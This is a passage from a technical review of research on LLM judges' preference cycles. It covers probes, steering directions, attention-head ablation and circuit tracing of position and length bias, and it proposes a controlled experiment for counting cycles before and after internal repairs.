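Probes can also extract an LLM judge's comparison of two texts from its activations. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two texts into a prompt and completed the judge's answer once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They trained a probe on the difference between the final-token activations for the two answers. On chatbot conversations, the probes reached an F1 score of about 0.8 against the majority verdict of human raters (1 would be perfect agreement). On six other datasets, even probes trained without human labels matched the correct or human answers better than the judges' own verdicts did, for all but one of about 15 models from four families.

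The probe may not read what produces the verdict, though. When Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction at the last token in every layer, the judges' F1 scores changed by at most 0.03. They consider this evidence against the judges using the direction. They suggest that the probe may detect whether the model agrees with a finished statement, since the prompt already contains an answer when the probe reads the activations. The probe's better agreement with people shows that the activations contain information the judge doesn't fully use, but it doesn't show that a scale produces the judge's verdicts.

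A model might also have separate scales for single attributes, such as how soon a reward arrives. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) computed a direction by subtracting Qwen3-32B's average activations on short-term answers from its average activations on long-term answers. The unsteered model chose the long-term option in 77% of new questions. Steering along this direction at one layer raised the share to 93%, and steering against it lowered the share to 34%. Steering along random directions changed the share by at most 5.6 percentage points.

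Steering along the direction also changed the model's answers to questions about money, which Mráz and Shenk had not used to find the direction. In these questions, the model chose between an amount now and a larger amount after a delay of between an hour and ten years. Without steering, the model was indifferent, on average, when the delayed amount was about 2.7 times the immediate one. Steering one way lowered this ratio to 1.1, and steering the other way raised it to 8.3.

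These effects required very large changes to the model's activations. The strongest steering on the first set of questions was 36% to 63% as large as the activations, compared with 6% in the experiments on Gemma. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so the direction may also represent those properties. The study covers one model with reasoning turned off. It can't detect cycles of three because every money question compared a payment now with a later one, so no three payments were all compared with one another.

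Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied a choice in which no answer is better than another. When asked for a number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B strongly favours 17. The researchers found a single neuron that affects this preference. When they set it to zero and asked for a number between 1 and 40, the share of 17s rose from 2% to 77%, on wordings they hadn't used to select the neuron. They found similar neurons in two related models, but none that met their criteria in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B.

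A smaller edit to the same neuron changed the most likely answer for only one of 18 wordings. For that wording, the answers 17 and 15 had been almost tied before the edit. The last column gives the change in the natural logarithm of each probability.

| Number | Probability before the edit | Probability after the edit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59.6% | 49.2% | −0.19 |
| 15 | 40.4% | 50.7% | +0.23 |
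| 23 | 0.000018% | 0.000010% | −0.59 |

The edit strengthens 17 against 23, because 23 drops even more than 17 does, but it makes 17 lose to 15. Huang and Liu describe this as rival-dependent competition. However, a number's score need not depend on its rival, since one change per number explains every comparison in the table. All the numbers also compete within one prompt, so their probabilities can't form a cycle. An edit that improves one comparison can worsen another, so anyone repairing a preference has to check the other pairs.

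Their follow-up experiments show how much later layers can matter. The researchers replaced two different sets of attention outputs in the edited run. Both replacements initially pushed the second digit from 5 towards 7 by about the same amount, but one had 4.5 times the final effect of the other. Holding parts of the last two layers fixed removed almost all of this difference. A score that a probe reads midway through the model may therefore not determine the answer.

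### Why a good probe doesn't show that choices are transitive

The probe in Gilg and colleagues' study computes one score for each task:

s = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations for the task, w is the direction and b is a constant. Because each task has a single score, the probe's ranking is transitive by construction, and so are the Thurstone utilities it learned to predict. A high correlation between the two only means that one consistent ranking resembles another. Any cycles in the choices were lost when the researchers fitted the utilities.

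Suppose a model chooses between pairs of tasks drawn from 3,000 harmless and 3,000 harmful ones. In every mixed pair, it picks the harmless task 95% of the time. Within each group, the tasks lie on a circle, and the model always prefers a task to those in the half-circle ahead of it. With enough comparisons, the harmless tasks will all get the same high utility and the harmful ones the same low utility, so a probe that detects only harm will predict the utilities with a correlation of 1. But if each pair is counted by the model's usual choice, about 6% of all sets of three tasks form cycles. A quarter of all sets lie within one group, and about a quarter of those form cycles, while the mixed sets form none.

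The correlation can also make a probe look better at predicting choices than it is. For the sadistic persona trained into Qwen, a probe's scores correlated at 0.71 with the utilities but put only 66% of pairs in the right order. Researchers have to test the choices themselves to learn whether they are transitive.

Training a linear probe on comparisons doesn't solve the problem if it reads each option separately. Its score for A over B is

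w · (x_A − x_B) = w · x_A − w · x_B,

which again is one score per option. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, makes this point about probes that predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison, because a probe trained on pairs did much better than one trained on single replies. After corrections to the evaluation, the two were almost equal, at 61.5% and 60.8%.

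A nonlinear network that reads both replies together can represent cycles. Kirin found that such a network was 65.6% accurate, compared with 64.9% for one that scores each reply separately. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so it remains unclear whether reading the replies together helps. Even a clear advantage wouldn't have settled how a model makes its own choices, because the labels came from people and the language model processed each reply separately, so neither reply could affect the other's activations.

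The judges in Maiya and colleagues' study saw both texts at once. A linear probe on the judges' activations can still produce cycles, because the activations for A and B together need not equal a fixed list of numbers for A minus a fixed list for B. Maiya and colleagues measured accuracy rather than cycles, but researchers could count the cycles in the probe's verdicts and compare them with those in the judge's own.

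### When an option's score depends on its rival

A model can pick the option with the higher internal score in every comparison and still produce a cycle, because an option's score can change depending on what it is compared with. Suppose A scores 2 against B's 1, B scores 2 against C's 1, and C scores 2 against A's 1. The model then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky's employer behaves like this, since the most experienced applicant scores high against a rival with a similar IQ and low against one with a clearly higher IQ.

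The steering results can't rule out the possibility that an option's score depends on what it is compared with. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, subtracting 1 from A's score and adding 1 to B's reverses the choice, whether or not A would have had the same score against C.

Behavioural experiments give some reason to suspect that scores depend on the alternatives. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated gains and losses of money. When they rated each outcome alone, each additional pound changed the rating less, and gains weighed more than equal losses. When they rated outcomes together, the ratings rose roughly in a straight line. When they chose between outcomes, the extra weight on gains largely disappeared. A score that a probe reads from a prompt with one option may therefore differ from the score in a comparison. As described earlier, Rajput and colleagues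 found that in the classifier Jev, an additional label shifts the odds between two others. The shift was at least as large when the labels had neutral names such as "Option 37", so the names can't be the whole cause.

Neither study looked at activations, and an option's score can depend on its rival without causing cycles. Suppose each option has a basic value, and its score in a comparison is that value minus half the rival's. The score then changes with the rival, but the gap between the two scores is always 1.5 times the difference between the basic values. The option with the higher basic value always scores higher, so the choices are transitive.

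### Reading the scores inside each comparison

To tell a fixed scale from a rival-dependent one, researchers would have to read each option's score inside every pair prompt. Write s(A|B) for A's score when its rival is B. The gap between them is

d(A, B) = s(A|B) − s(B|A).

On a fixed scale, the three gaps d(A, B), d(B, C) and d(C, A) add up to zero. The table shows this for basic values of 3, 2 and 1, alongside the two kinds of rival-dependent score described above. Each cell gives the first option's score, then the second's.

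| Kind of score | A against B | B against C | C against A | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| Basic value minus half the rival's | 2, 0.5 | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Rival-dependent with a cycle | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 |

Researchers should apply this test to cycles that persist across repeated samples and both presentation orders. If the score gaps add up to clearly more than zero in the direction of the cycle, the scores changed between comparisons. If they add up to zero, the model probably errs in comparing the scores or in turning the result into an answer. Sets of three options without a cycle would show how far measurement error alone moves the sum from zero.

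Researchers would have to read each option's score when it comes second, after its rival, which requires both orders of every pair. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. If option A comes first, the activations at its tokens are the same whatever rival follows, and a score read there looks fixed even if the model later revises it. Reading every option in second place also keeps position constant, which matters because position can have a large effect on such readings. For example, one of Kirin's trained evaluators picked the preferred reply 95% of the time when that reply came first, but only 19% of the time when it came second.

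The activations at the end of the prompt may already contain the decision, so reading both scores there could mislead, even though it seems simpler. When Gilg and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message with those from a run with the two tasks in the opposite order, the choice flipped in 57% of cases. A probe that detects the decision would give the winner a high score in every comparison. In a cycle, the gaps between the winners' and losers' scores would then add up to more than zero even if the model's underlying scale were fixed.

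Training the probe on prompts with a single option, as Gilg and colleagues did, reduces this risk because those prompts contain no decision to detect. But such a probe may miss any part of the score that exists only in comparisons, so a sum of zero would be weaker evidence for a fixed scale.

Nobody appears to have published this measurement. The closest work is *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026), which reads a score for each option in four-answer multiple-choice questions. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. A probe trained on school science questions also identified the right answer every time in a simple task about colours, at least in the middle and late layers. The winning option's position could be read from the activations right after the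 last option, but its letter only later. These questions had correct answers, though, and Wong and colleagues studied when the model settles on one, not whether an option's score changes when the other options change.

Gilg and colleagues have most of what the measurement requires. For the copying experiment, they ran Gemma on every pair among 100 tasks, in both orders and five times per order, which is enough to count the cycles among all 161,700 sets of three tasks. They could apply their existing probe to the second task in each prompt. They would first need to check that it still predicts utilities there, because probes that read a task's own tokens were less accurate than those that read the end of the message.

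## Which internal mechanisms make verdicts inconsistent?

In LLM judges, a small set of attention heads carries a large part of position bias, and removing those heads weakens the bias. Researchers have also found directions in the activations for length and for cues such as "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful", and studied how a judge can give conflicting answers when only the output format changes. All of these findings concern verdicts about text. None of the studies counted preference cycles, so the link from these mechanisms to cycles is inferred.

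### Decoding, influencing and using information

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) warn against confusing three claims about a judge's activations: that a probe can decode some information from them, that changing them changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information when it decided. These correspond to the earlier distinction between information that is available, information that a choice is susceptible to, and information that the model recruits.

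One of these claims can be true of a model when another is false. Gemma's preference direction, for example, predicted choices and could change them, but removing it left nearly all choices the same. Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost no correlation (0.06 across 39 judges) between how early an intervention could change a judge's verdict and how much a probe improved on that verdict. They claim that people's preferences can be decoded from judges' activations and that changing activations changes verdicts, but they do not claim that judges use the information the probes find.

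### What the activations contain beyond the verdict

LLMBar is a benchmark of paired answers, and in its adversarial part the worse answer in each pair looks better. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families on this part. Averaged over both presentation orders, the verdicts agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Agreement was 48.3% before averaging, so position bias had hidden part of the problem. It can do this because a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, more often than one that picks the longer answer on this benchmark.

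The researchers then trained a probe on each judge's activations at the point where it gives its verdict, using people's choices as labels. On pairs left out of the training data, the probes agreed with people 84.6% of the time.

Much of this success could come from length, since always picking the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the statistical influence of length and eight other surface features, agreement fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probes reached 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. This is the fairest comparison because length can't raise the probes' score, and the gap between probes and verdicts shrinks from 39 percentage points to 20.

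The activations therefore contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect. But the probes had an advantage, because they learned from labelled examples what people reward on this benchmark. Activations represent much of a text's content, and a probe might use them to form a judgment that the judge never makes. Gilg and colleagues addressed a similar worry by training a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, and the same control would be useful for judges.

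The probes also helped much less on other benchmarks. The table shows the average agreement with people for the same 50 judges. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the length of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
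| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend checking, before training a probe, how well length alone predicts people's choices. Across the eight benchmarks, the better length predicted those choices, the more a probe tended to improve on the raw verdict (rank correlation 0.90). However, probes that had partly learned length would produce the same pattern. On RewardBench 2, surface features alone predict people's choices 98% of the time. With the influence of those features removed, the probes did only 8.6 percentage points better than with shuffled labels.

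Probes gave no advantage on two benchmarks in Indian languages, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge can't favor an answer for being longer or coming first when there is only one. But the test is weak, because neither the judges' scores (correlations of −0.006 and 0.013) nor the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053) agreed with people's. The activations may have held little usable information about quality in these tasks. Each benchmark also had only 80 human scores.

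### Which components carry position and length bias?

To find where a verdict forms, Mukherjee and Sitaram used activation patching on 41 of the judges, copying the activations at the final position from one presentation order to the other at ten depths in the network. In the median judge, the copied activations first flipped most verdicts 58% of the way through the layers. Applying the model's own output layer to intermediate activations yielded the verdict only after 91% of the layers. The information that decides the verdict is thus present by the middle layers, but only later layers can turn it into an answer. The depth is approximate because the researchers used only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

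They then looked for the source of position bias by ablating attention heads. Ablating the heads with the largest effect reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on other benchmarks, by 51%, so their effect isn't specific to one dataset. These heads evidently contribute to position bias in the unmodified judges, but other components must contribute too, because about half to two thirds of the bias remained.

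Length bias worked differently. The researchers found a direction in each judge's activations that represents length and removed it. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overshoot, but the verdicts agreed with people no more often than before. A judge that can no longer rely on length may use another surface feature instead or choose almost at random.

### Why attribution can point to the wrong components

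Removing components one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate their importance with direct logit attribution instead. Every component adds its output to the activations, so a single run is enough to calculate how much each one contributed directly to the difference between the logits for "A" and "B".

Direct attribution misses indirect effects. Suppose an attention head in an early layer copies the information "this answer came first" to the final position, and a later component uses this information to add 2 to the logit for A. Direct attribution gives the later component a score of 2 and the head a score of 0, even though removing the head would also remove the 2 points.

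Mukherjee and Sitaram compared components' attribution scores with the effects of removing (ablating) them. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31, and the correlation was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer 30, whereas removal had its largest effect at layer 18. About 82% of the biased effect was indirect. Someone who used attribution to decide which heads to remove would often pick the wrong ones, so a proposed repair needs an ablation test before anyone relies on it.

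### Does inconsistency arise when a model formats its answer?

A judge can also contradict itself about the same input. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This contradiction is mild, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The study examined whether such conflicts arise in the judgment itself or when the model turns that judgment into an answer.

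They studied five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on five tasks, including judging grammar, the similarity of two sentences and the helpfulness of a chatbot's response. Their method traces connections between components, where a component is either an attention head or an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately:

1. Run the model on two texts of equal length with opposite labels, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and ask for a rating from 1 to 5.
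2. For each connection, multiply the difference in the sender's activations between the two runs by the gradient at the receiver, which measures how strongly a small change there would affect the rating.
3. Rank the connections by the result and keep the strongest, typically 200. For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, there were about 1.46 million candidates.
4. Repeat this on the same texts with a yes-or-no question.

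The connections shared by both circuits form the "Latent Evaluator." The rest are "Task Formatters," which are specific to one output format and mostly lie in late layers.

This is also a form of attribution, but the gradient passes through all later layers and so includes indirect effects. It is still an approximation, so Feldhus and colleagues checked it by patching. They ran the model on one text and replaced only the values of the selected connections with those from a run on the other text. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, patching at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating, while patching random connections recovered almost none.

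Which connections are included in the circuit still depends on the method. When another algorithm tested connections one by one on ten pairs of texts, only 2% to 3% of the connections it selected were also in the original circuit. The overlap in components was larger, at 16% to 31%. Claims about a general region of the network are therefore safer than claims about a particular connection.

### Is the evaluating circuit specific to judging?

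Removing a circuit might damage verdicts only because the model needs it for every task. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by setting the Latent Evaluator's components to zero and asking the models knowledge questions. As a control, they removed the same number of heads and MLPs, chosen at random from outside the circuit, three times per model. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine.

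| Model | Intact | Evaluator removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |

In four models, removing the evaluator hurt performance on nearly all the knowledge tests less than removing random components did, or didn't hurt it at all. In a separate experiment, the models' ratings collapsed as the researchers replaced the activations along more of the evaluator's connections with activations from the opposite text. They conclude that the evaluator is mainly used for judgment in these four models.

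The control may favor the evaluator, though, because the evaluator lies in the middle and late layers, while the random components could come from any layer. Removing an early MLP can disrupt all later layers, so random removal might look worse only because it reaches earlier layers. A control matched for depth would settle this. The two smallest models also lost about 30 percentage points without the evaluator, so it can't be used only for judging.

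Gemma-3-12B is the clear exception, because it lost far more knowledge without the evaluator than without random components. Removing three of the evaluator's attention heads lowered its scores on three knowledge subjects by 14 to 18 percentage points, while removing three random heads had no effect. It was also the model in which the selected connections failed to recover ratings of helpfulness and of restaurant and business reviews. The larger Gemma-3-27B passed both tests, but like the 12B version, it got worse at completing factual statements from memory without the evaluator. The Qwen and Llama models did not. A repair that edits this circuit could therefore damage factual knowledge in some models but not others.

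### How well does a judgment transfer between formats?

To test whether a model's numerical ratings and yes-or-no answers share one judgment, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the evaluator's activations while the model rated a text 5 out of 5. They then copied these activations into a yes-or-no run where the model was about to reject a text. If the evaluator carries the shared judgment, the answer should change to "Yes" or its equivalent.

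In Qwen2.5-7B, it did so in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on the fifth. In the other four models, more than half of the answers flipped in only two of 19 combinations of model and task. Feldhus and colleagues think the failures occur because the formatters often don't pass the judgment on, particularly when several answers compete. When the options were "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", fewer than 5% of answers flipped in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. But only 5% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers about sentence similarity flipped, even though there were just two options, so the number of options can't fully explain the failures.

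The researchers acknowledge that the failures might have another cause. If the evaluator represents a judgment differently in each format, copying it across would fail even with perfect formatters. Their steering results don't rule out either explanation. Steering with a direction computed from grammar ratings raised ratings of logical consistency in all five models, from 2.75 to 4.94 in Qwen2.5-7B. A direction computed from yes-or-no answers about similarity didn't reliably raise similarity ratings, and in two models the ratings fell. Format-specific output parts are a plausible source of the inconsistency, but the evidence is incomplete.

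Feldhus and colleagues bypassed the output format by reading an evaluator's judgment from a direction in one of its attention heads. If formatting spoiled good judgments, this should have improved agreement with people's labels. On helpfulness, the judgment read this way correlated better with those labels than the printed rating did in four of five models, but by at most 0.022. On reviews, it correlated worse in four of five. Bypassing the output stage this way might make a judge more consistent across formats, but it would do little for accuracy on these tasks.

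### Cues that shift single scores

Judges also respond to information attached to a text. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of cue. The cues included a claimed author, a claim that the answer had been carefully revised, and a note on earlier reviewers' opinions. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mean score from 5.84 to 4.28, but a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, to 5.38. Unfavourable cues lowered scores in all seven judges, while favourable ones had little effect on average.

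The paper treats every such shift as bias because the answer's content stays the same. This is debatable for some cues. If most reviewers did find an answer unhelpful, a judge that takes their opinion into account isn't necessarily biased.

Xu, Li and colleagues compared the activations of three open-weight judges with and without each cue, and computed a direction for each type of cue. Adding a cue's direction to a run without the cue lowered the scores as the cue did, and subtracting it from a run with the cue raised them again. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. They claim only that the direction is sufficient to produce the bias, not that judges normally rely on it.

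Even this effect may not be specific to a cue. The researchers computed the directions only from examples in which the score had moved by at least two points, so each direction may partly represent "give a lower score". They tested this by swapping in the direction for a different cue. It had less than half the effect of the right one but about three to four times the effect of a random direction, which suggests that part of each direction is shared. For the reviewer note, the chosen layer was at the very end of Llama-3.1-8B, where a direction can act on the printed score almost directly.

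The directions also helped predict failures, defined as drops of at least one point when the researchers added an unfavourable cue. A simple predictor based on them reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given only the text and no training examples reached about 0.63. A more complex predictor did better than the simple one on the benchmarks used in training but fell to 0.75 on the new ones. The new benchmarks were tested with the same seven kinds of cue, so it's unclear whether the method would detect a bias caused by a different kind.

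Mukherjee and Sitaram tried something similar with pairs, discarding the decisions with the lowest confidence. On LLMBar, a probe's confidence was a far better guide to which decisions to discard than the judge's own, which made the results worse. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the judge's own confidence was slightly better than the probe's.

### How a bias turns into a cycle

A bias produces a cycle by itself only if its effect on an answer's score changes from one comparison to another. Suppose three answers have quality scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words. A judge that adds 1.25 points per 100 words gives them totals of 4.25, 4.5 and 4.75. This reverses the correct order, but the ranking is consistent because each answer has the same total in every comparison. A reviewer note that always lowers an answer's score by the same amount also leaves the ranking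 consistent.

Now suppose the judge ignores small differences in length but adds 2.5 points to an answer that is at least 150 words longer than its rival. A beats B by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 2 to 1. But C is 200 words longer than A, so it beats A by 3.5 to 3. The judge's preferences form a cycle for the same reason as those of Tversky's employer, who ignored small differences in intelligence.

Removing the length bonus would break the cycle in the threshold case. If the bonus is a fixed amount per word, removing it would correct the ranking but leave the cycle rate at zero. A fixed bonus can also add cycles indirectly by making answers harder to tell apart. At exactly one point per 100 words, all three answers have a total of 4, and random errors would then produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Predicting how removing a length direction will affect cycles therefore requires knowing which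 kind of bias the direction carries.

Position bias always depends on the comparison, because the same answer can come first in one pair and second in another. The table shows the earlier example with different bonuses for coming first. In that example, A, B and C score 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and every pair appears in alphabetical order.

| Bonus for coming first | A and B | B and C | A and C | Result |
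|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A wins | B wins | A wins | Ranking A, B, C |
| 1 | A wins | B wins | C wins | Cycle |
| 0.67 | A wins | B wins | C wins | Cycle |
| 0.46 | B wins | C wins | C wins | Ranking C, B, A |

If the bonus started at 1, ablating attention heads to reduce it by 33%, the low end of what Mukherjee and Sitaram achieved, would leave the cycle in place. A 54% reduction, the high end, would remove the cycle and reveal the judge's underlying ranking. But halving a bonus of 2 would create a cycle where there was none, because at 2 the bias is so strong that the judge follows the presentation order, which happens to be transitive. A rise in the cycle rate after ablation could therefore be a sign of progress, and researchers would have to measure position bias as well to tell.

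None of the three studies can show which of these cases applies to real judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram had judges compare two answers at a time, but they measured bias and agreement with people, not transitivity across three answers. The judges in the other two studies assessed one text at a time, so they gave no pairwise verdicts that could form a cycle. The position-bias heads are the most promising place to look, because they affect pairwise verdicts and their effect carries over to new benchmarks. But if the bias is about equally strong for every pair, averaging the verdicts over both presentation orders would remove the same cycles without changing the model.

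## What research would make internal repairs reliable?

No published study appears to have counted a language model's preference cycles before and after a change to its activations. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an internal repair works. The closest results concern position bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram reduced it by ablating attention heads, but reducing bias need not reduce cycles. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) compared language models' rankings of the same candidates shown in different orders. They found that balancing how often each position did well didn't necessarily make the models' pairwise preferences stable or coherent.

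### Why a cycle is hard to trace inside a model

A researcher can only detect a preference cycle by comparing at least three runs of the model. Suppose a judge's logits favour A over B by 0.5, B over C by 0.5 and C over A by 0.3. The researcher can trace the 0.5 in the first run back to particular heads and layers, but nothing about that run is abnormal, because preferring A to B is only inconsistent in combination with the other two preferences.

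Most interpretability methods explain one run or compare two. Patching uses two runs, and steering directions usually come from pairs of runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) derives a direction for impatience from prompts that differ only in which answer is filled in. The same method doesn't work for preference cycles. Being part of a cycle isn't a property of any one prompt, so no two prompts differ only in that respect.

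Breaking a single cycle is also too easy to be good evidence that a repair works. Reversing any one of its three choices breaks it, even if that choice was correct, and the damage appears elsewhere in the graph. If a model ranks 50 options consistently and an edit reverses its choice between the 10th and the 30th, the edit creates 19 new three-option cycles, one for each option in between.

Consistency training compares separate runs of a model. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) penalize differences between a model's internal states on two versions of the same prompt. If the two versions presented the same pair of texts in opposite orders, this might reduce a judge's position bias. Extending the method to preference cycles would take three runs and a penalty on their combined result.

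A penalty that applies only when all three choices point the same way around the triple would be better than one that pushes the three log-odds around it to add up to zero. The zero-sum penalty enforces the Bradley–Terry formula, which is stricter than transitivity, so it would also change the earlier judge that follows one order 90% of the time for every pair, although its preferences contain no cycle. Training for consistency also gives the model no information about which of its conflicting answers is right, and Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that such training can reinforce misalignment a model already has.

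### A proposed experiment

No published study has carried out the design proposed here. It needs an open-weight model and two non-overlapping sets of 50 options. Researchers use the development set to find a mechanism and the test set to check whether changing it helps. Each set contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 24,500 answers per set. If the model answers without reasoning, researchers can instead read its first-token probabilities, which gives more precise results from 2,450 prompts.

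1. Count the cycles in both sets, for each presentation order separately and after averaging the two. Compare the counts with simulations of a single ordering plus noise.
2. In the development set, flag the arrows that graph repair would remove.
3. Test whether the model's activations identify wrong arrows better than the choice margin (how far the choice probability is from 1/2).
4. Still in the development set, choose a mechanism and the strength of the intervention. Then fix both, along with the criteria for success.
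5. Apply the intervention to the test set and count the cycles again.

Comparing city populations would be a good first task, because every pair has a known answer and Chawla and colleagues found choices that violate a single ordering. Later tasks could use moral dilemmas and choices between chatbots' answers to the same instruction, since neither can be settled by looking up a fact.

Noise can still be large with 20 answers per pair. If a model follows one ranking only 60% of the time, its majority answer would contradict that ranking in about 19% of pairs, with ties broken at random, and its majority answers would form cycles in about 15% of triples. An intervention that made this model more decisive, or a lower temperature, would remove most of these cycles without changing the ranking. Researchers should therefore refit the noise baseline after the intervention and measure how much cycles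 fell beyond what the change in noise explains. *Can LLMs Rank?* likewise treats contradictions within one set of answers and changes between repeated sets as separate problems.

Many of the cycles found in the first measurement would disappear in a second one even without an intervention, so counting how many are gone afterward overstates the intervention's effect. The model in the last example has no stable cycles. If researchers asked it again about the triples that had been cyclic, only about 15% would be cyclic the second time, so an intervention with no effect would seem to have removed about 85% of the cycles.

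The table lists the comparisons that would separate a real repair from effects like these.

| Compare the intervention with | Question |
|---|---|
| New answers from the unmodified model | How many cycles disappear by chance? |
| Random heads or directions in the same layers | Would any disturbance of this size do the same? |
| A lower temperature | Is the model only more decisive? |
| Averaging over both orders | Does the intervention do more than cancel position bias? |
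| Graph repair of the unmodified model's answers | Does changing the model give a better ranking than changing its output? |

The last two comparisons set a high standard for internal repairs because neither alternative changes the model. Xu and colleagues removed every cycle among 20 chatbots by averaging a judge's verdicts. Graph repair always removes every cycle, so an internal repair can beat it only by producing a better ranking, for example one that agrees more closely with the true order of the cities.

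Random interventions are an important control because they often have sizeable effects too. *CARAT* (2026), a study of language models for materials science, ablated five attention heads that seemed to read a particular item in the prompt. Accuracy fell by 4.69 percentage points, but ablating five random heads lowered it by up to 2.93. In an early analysis of reward models, Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of about 0.97 between attribution scores and causal effects. A check against random heads showed that this was an artifact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

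It would be reasonable to compare the targeted intervention with twenty random ones. If the targeted intervention were no better than random, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of removing more preference cycles than any of the random ones. This comparison takes 49,000 prompts when preferences are measured with first-token probabilities.

### Why the test needs new options

Holding out pairs isn't enough, because the same option can appear in both the development and the test pairs. Gilg and colleagues chose the layer for steering Gemma on 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on 150 separately sampled pairs. Two pairs were in both samples, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first sample. The effect was so large that this overlap hardly threatens their result, but a small fall in the cycle rate could come entirely from options the intervention was tuned on.

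Shared options also make the results look more precise than they are. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the standard models treat all comparisons as independent, which is often unrealistic. Triples are even less independent than pairs, since with 50 options each pair belongs to 48 triples and each option to 1,176. In the earlier example, the model ranks them all perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first. Correcting that one choice removes 48 cycles, which a formula that assumes independence would wrongly count as 48 separate successes.

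Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling options instead of triples. They draw 50 options from the test set with replacement and recalculate the change in cycles for triples of three different options. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the result depends on which options were in the set. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* resamples whole scenarios in a similar way to test whether steering changes how much context affects a model's moral choices.

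### Do activations identify wrong choices better than the choice margin?

A repair that changes only wrong choices needs a way to find them, and the choice margin is a strong baseline. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the commercial classifier Jev gave its choice a probability below 0.5 in a fifth of the pairs, presumably because it could also declare a tie. Swapping the two statements changed 37% of these choices, and those changes made up about 84% of all changes, so researchers could find most unstable choices without access to activations.

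The margin is less useful when a bias makes the model confident. A judge that strongly favours long answers will have wide margins on the pairs where length misleads it. Mukherjee and Sitaram's results fit this pattern. They compared several ways of improving six judges on four benchmarks, giving each method the same 256 human labels. A probe on the activations matched people's choices 68% of the time, compared with 60% for averaging over both orders and 62% for prompting the judge to ignore length and position. The probe's advantage came from the two benchmarks where length predicts people's choices, and it was about zero on the other two.

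So the test in step 3 should score wide and narrow margins separately. If a probe detects only the mistakes that could already be found from narrow margins, the activations add no information. If it also detects mistakes with wide margins, it might locate the arrows that graph repair gets wrong, such as those in the earlier example of length bias.

Researchers also need to define what makes a choice wrong. A choice about city populations is wrong if it contradicts the census, and a verdict is wrong if most people disagree with it. For moral dilemmas, researchers can only check whether a choice stays the same when the question is reworded or the order of the options is reversed, and a stable choice may still be wrong.

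### Can steering change the intended choices?

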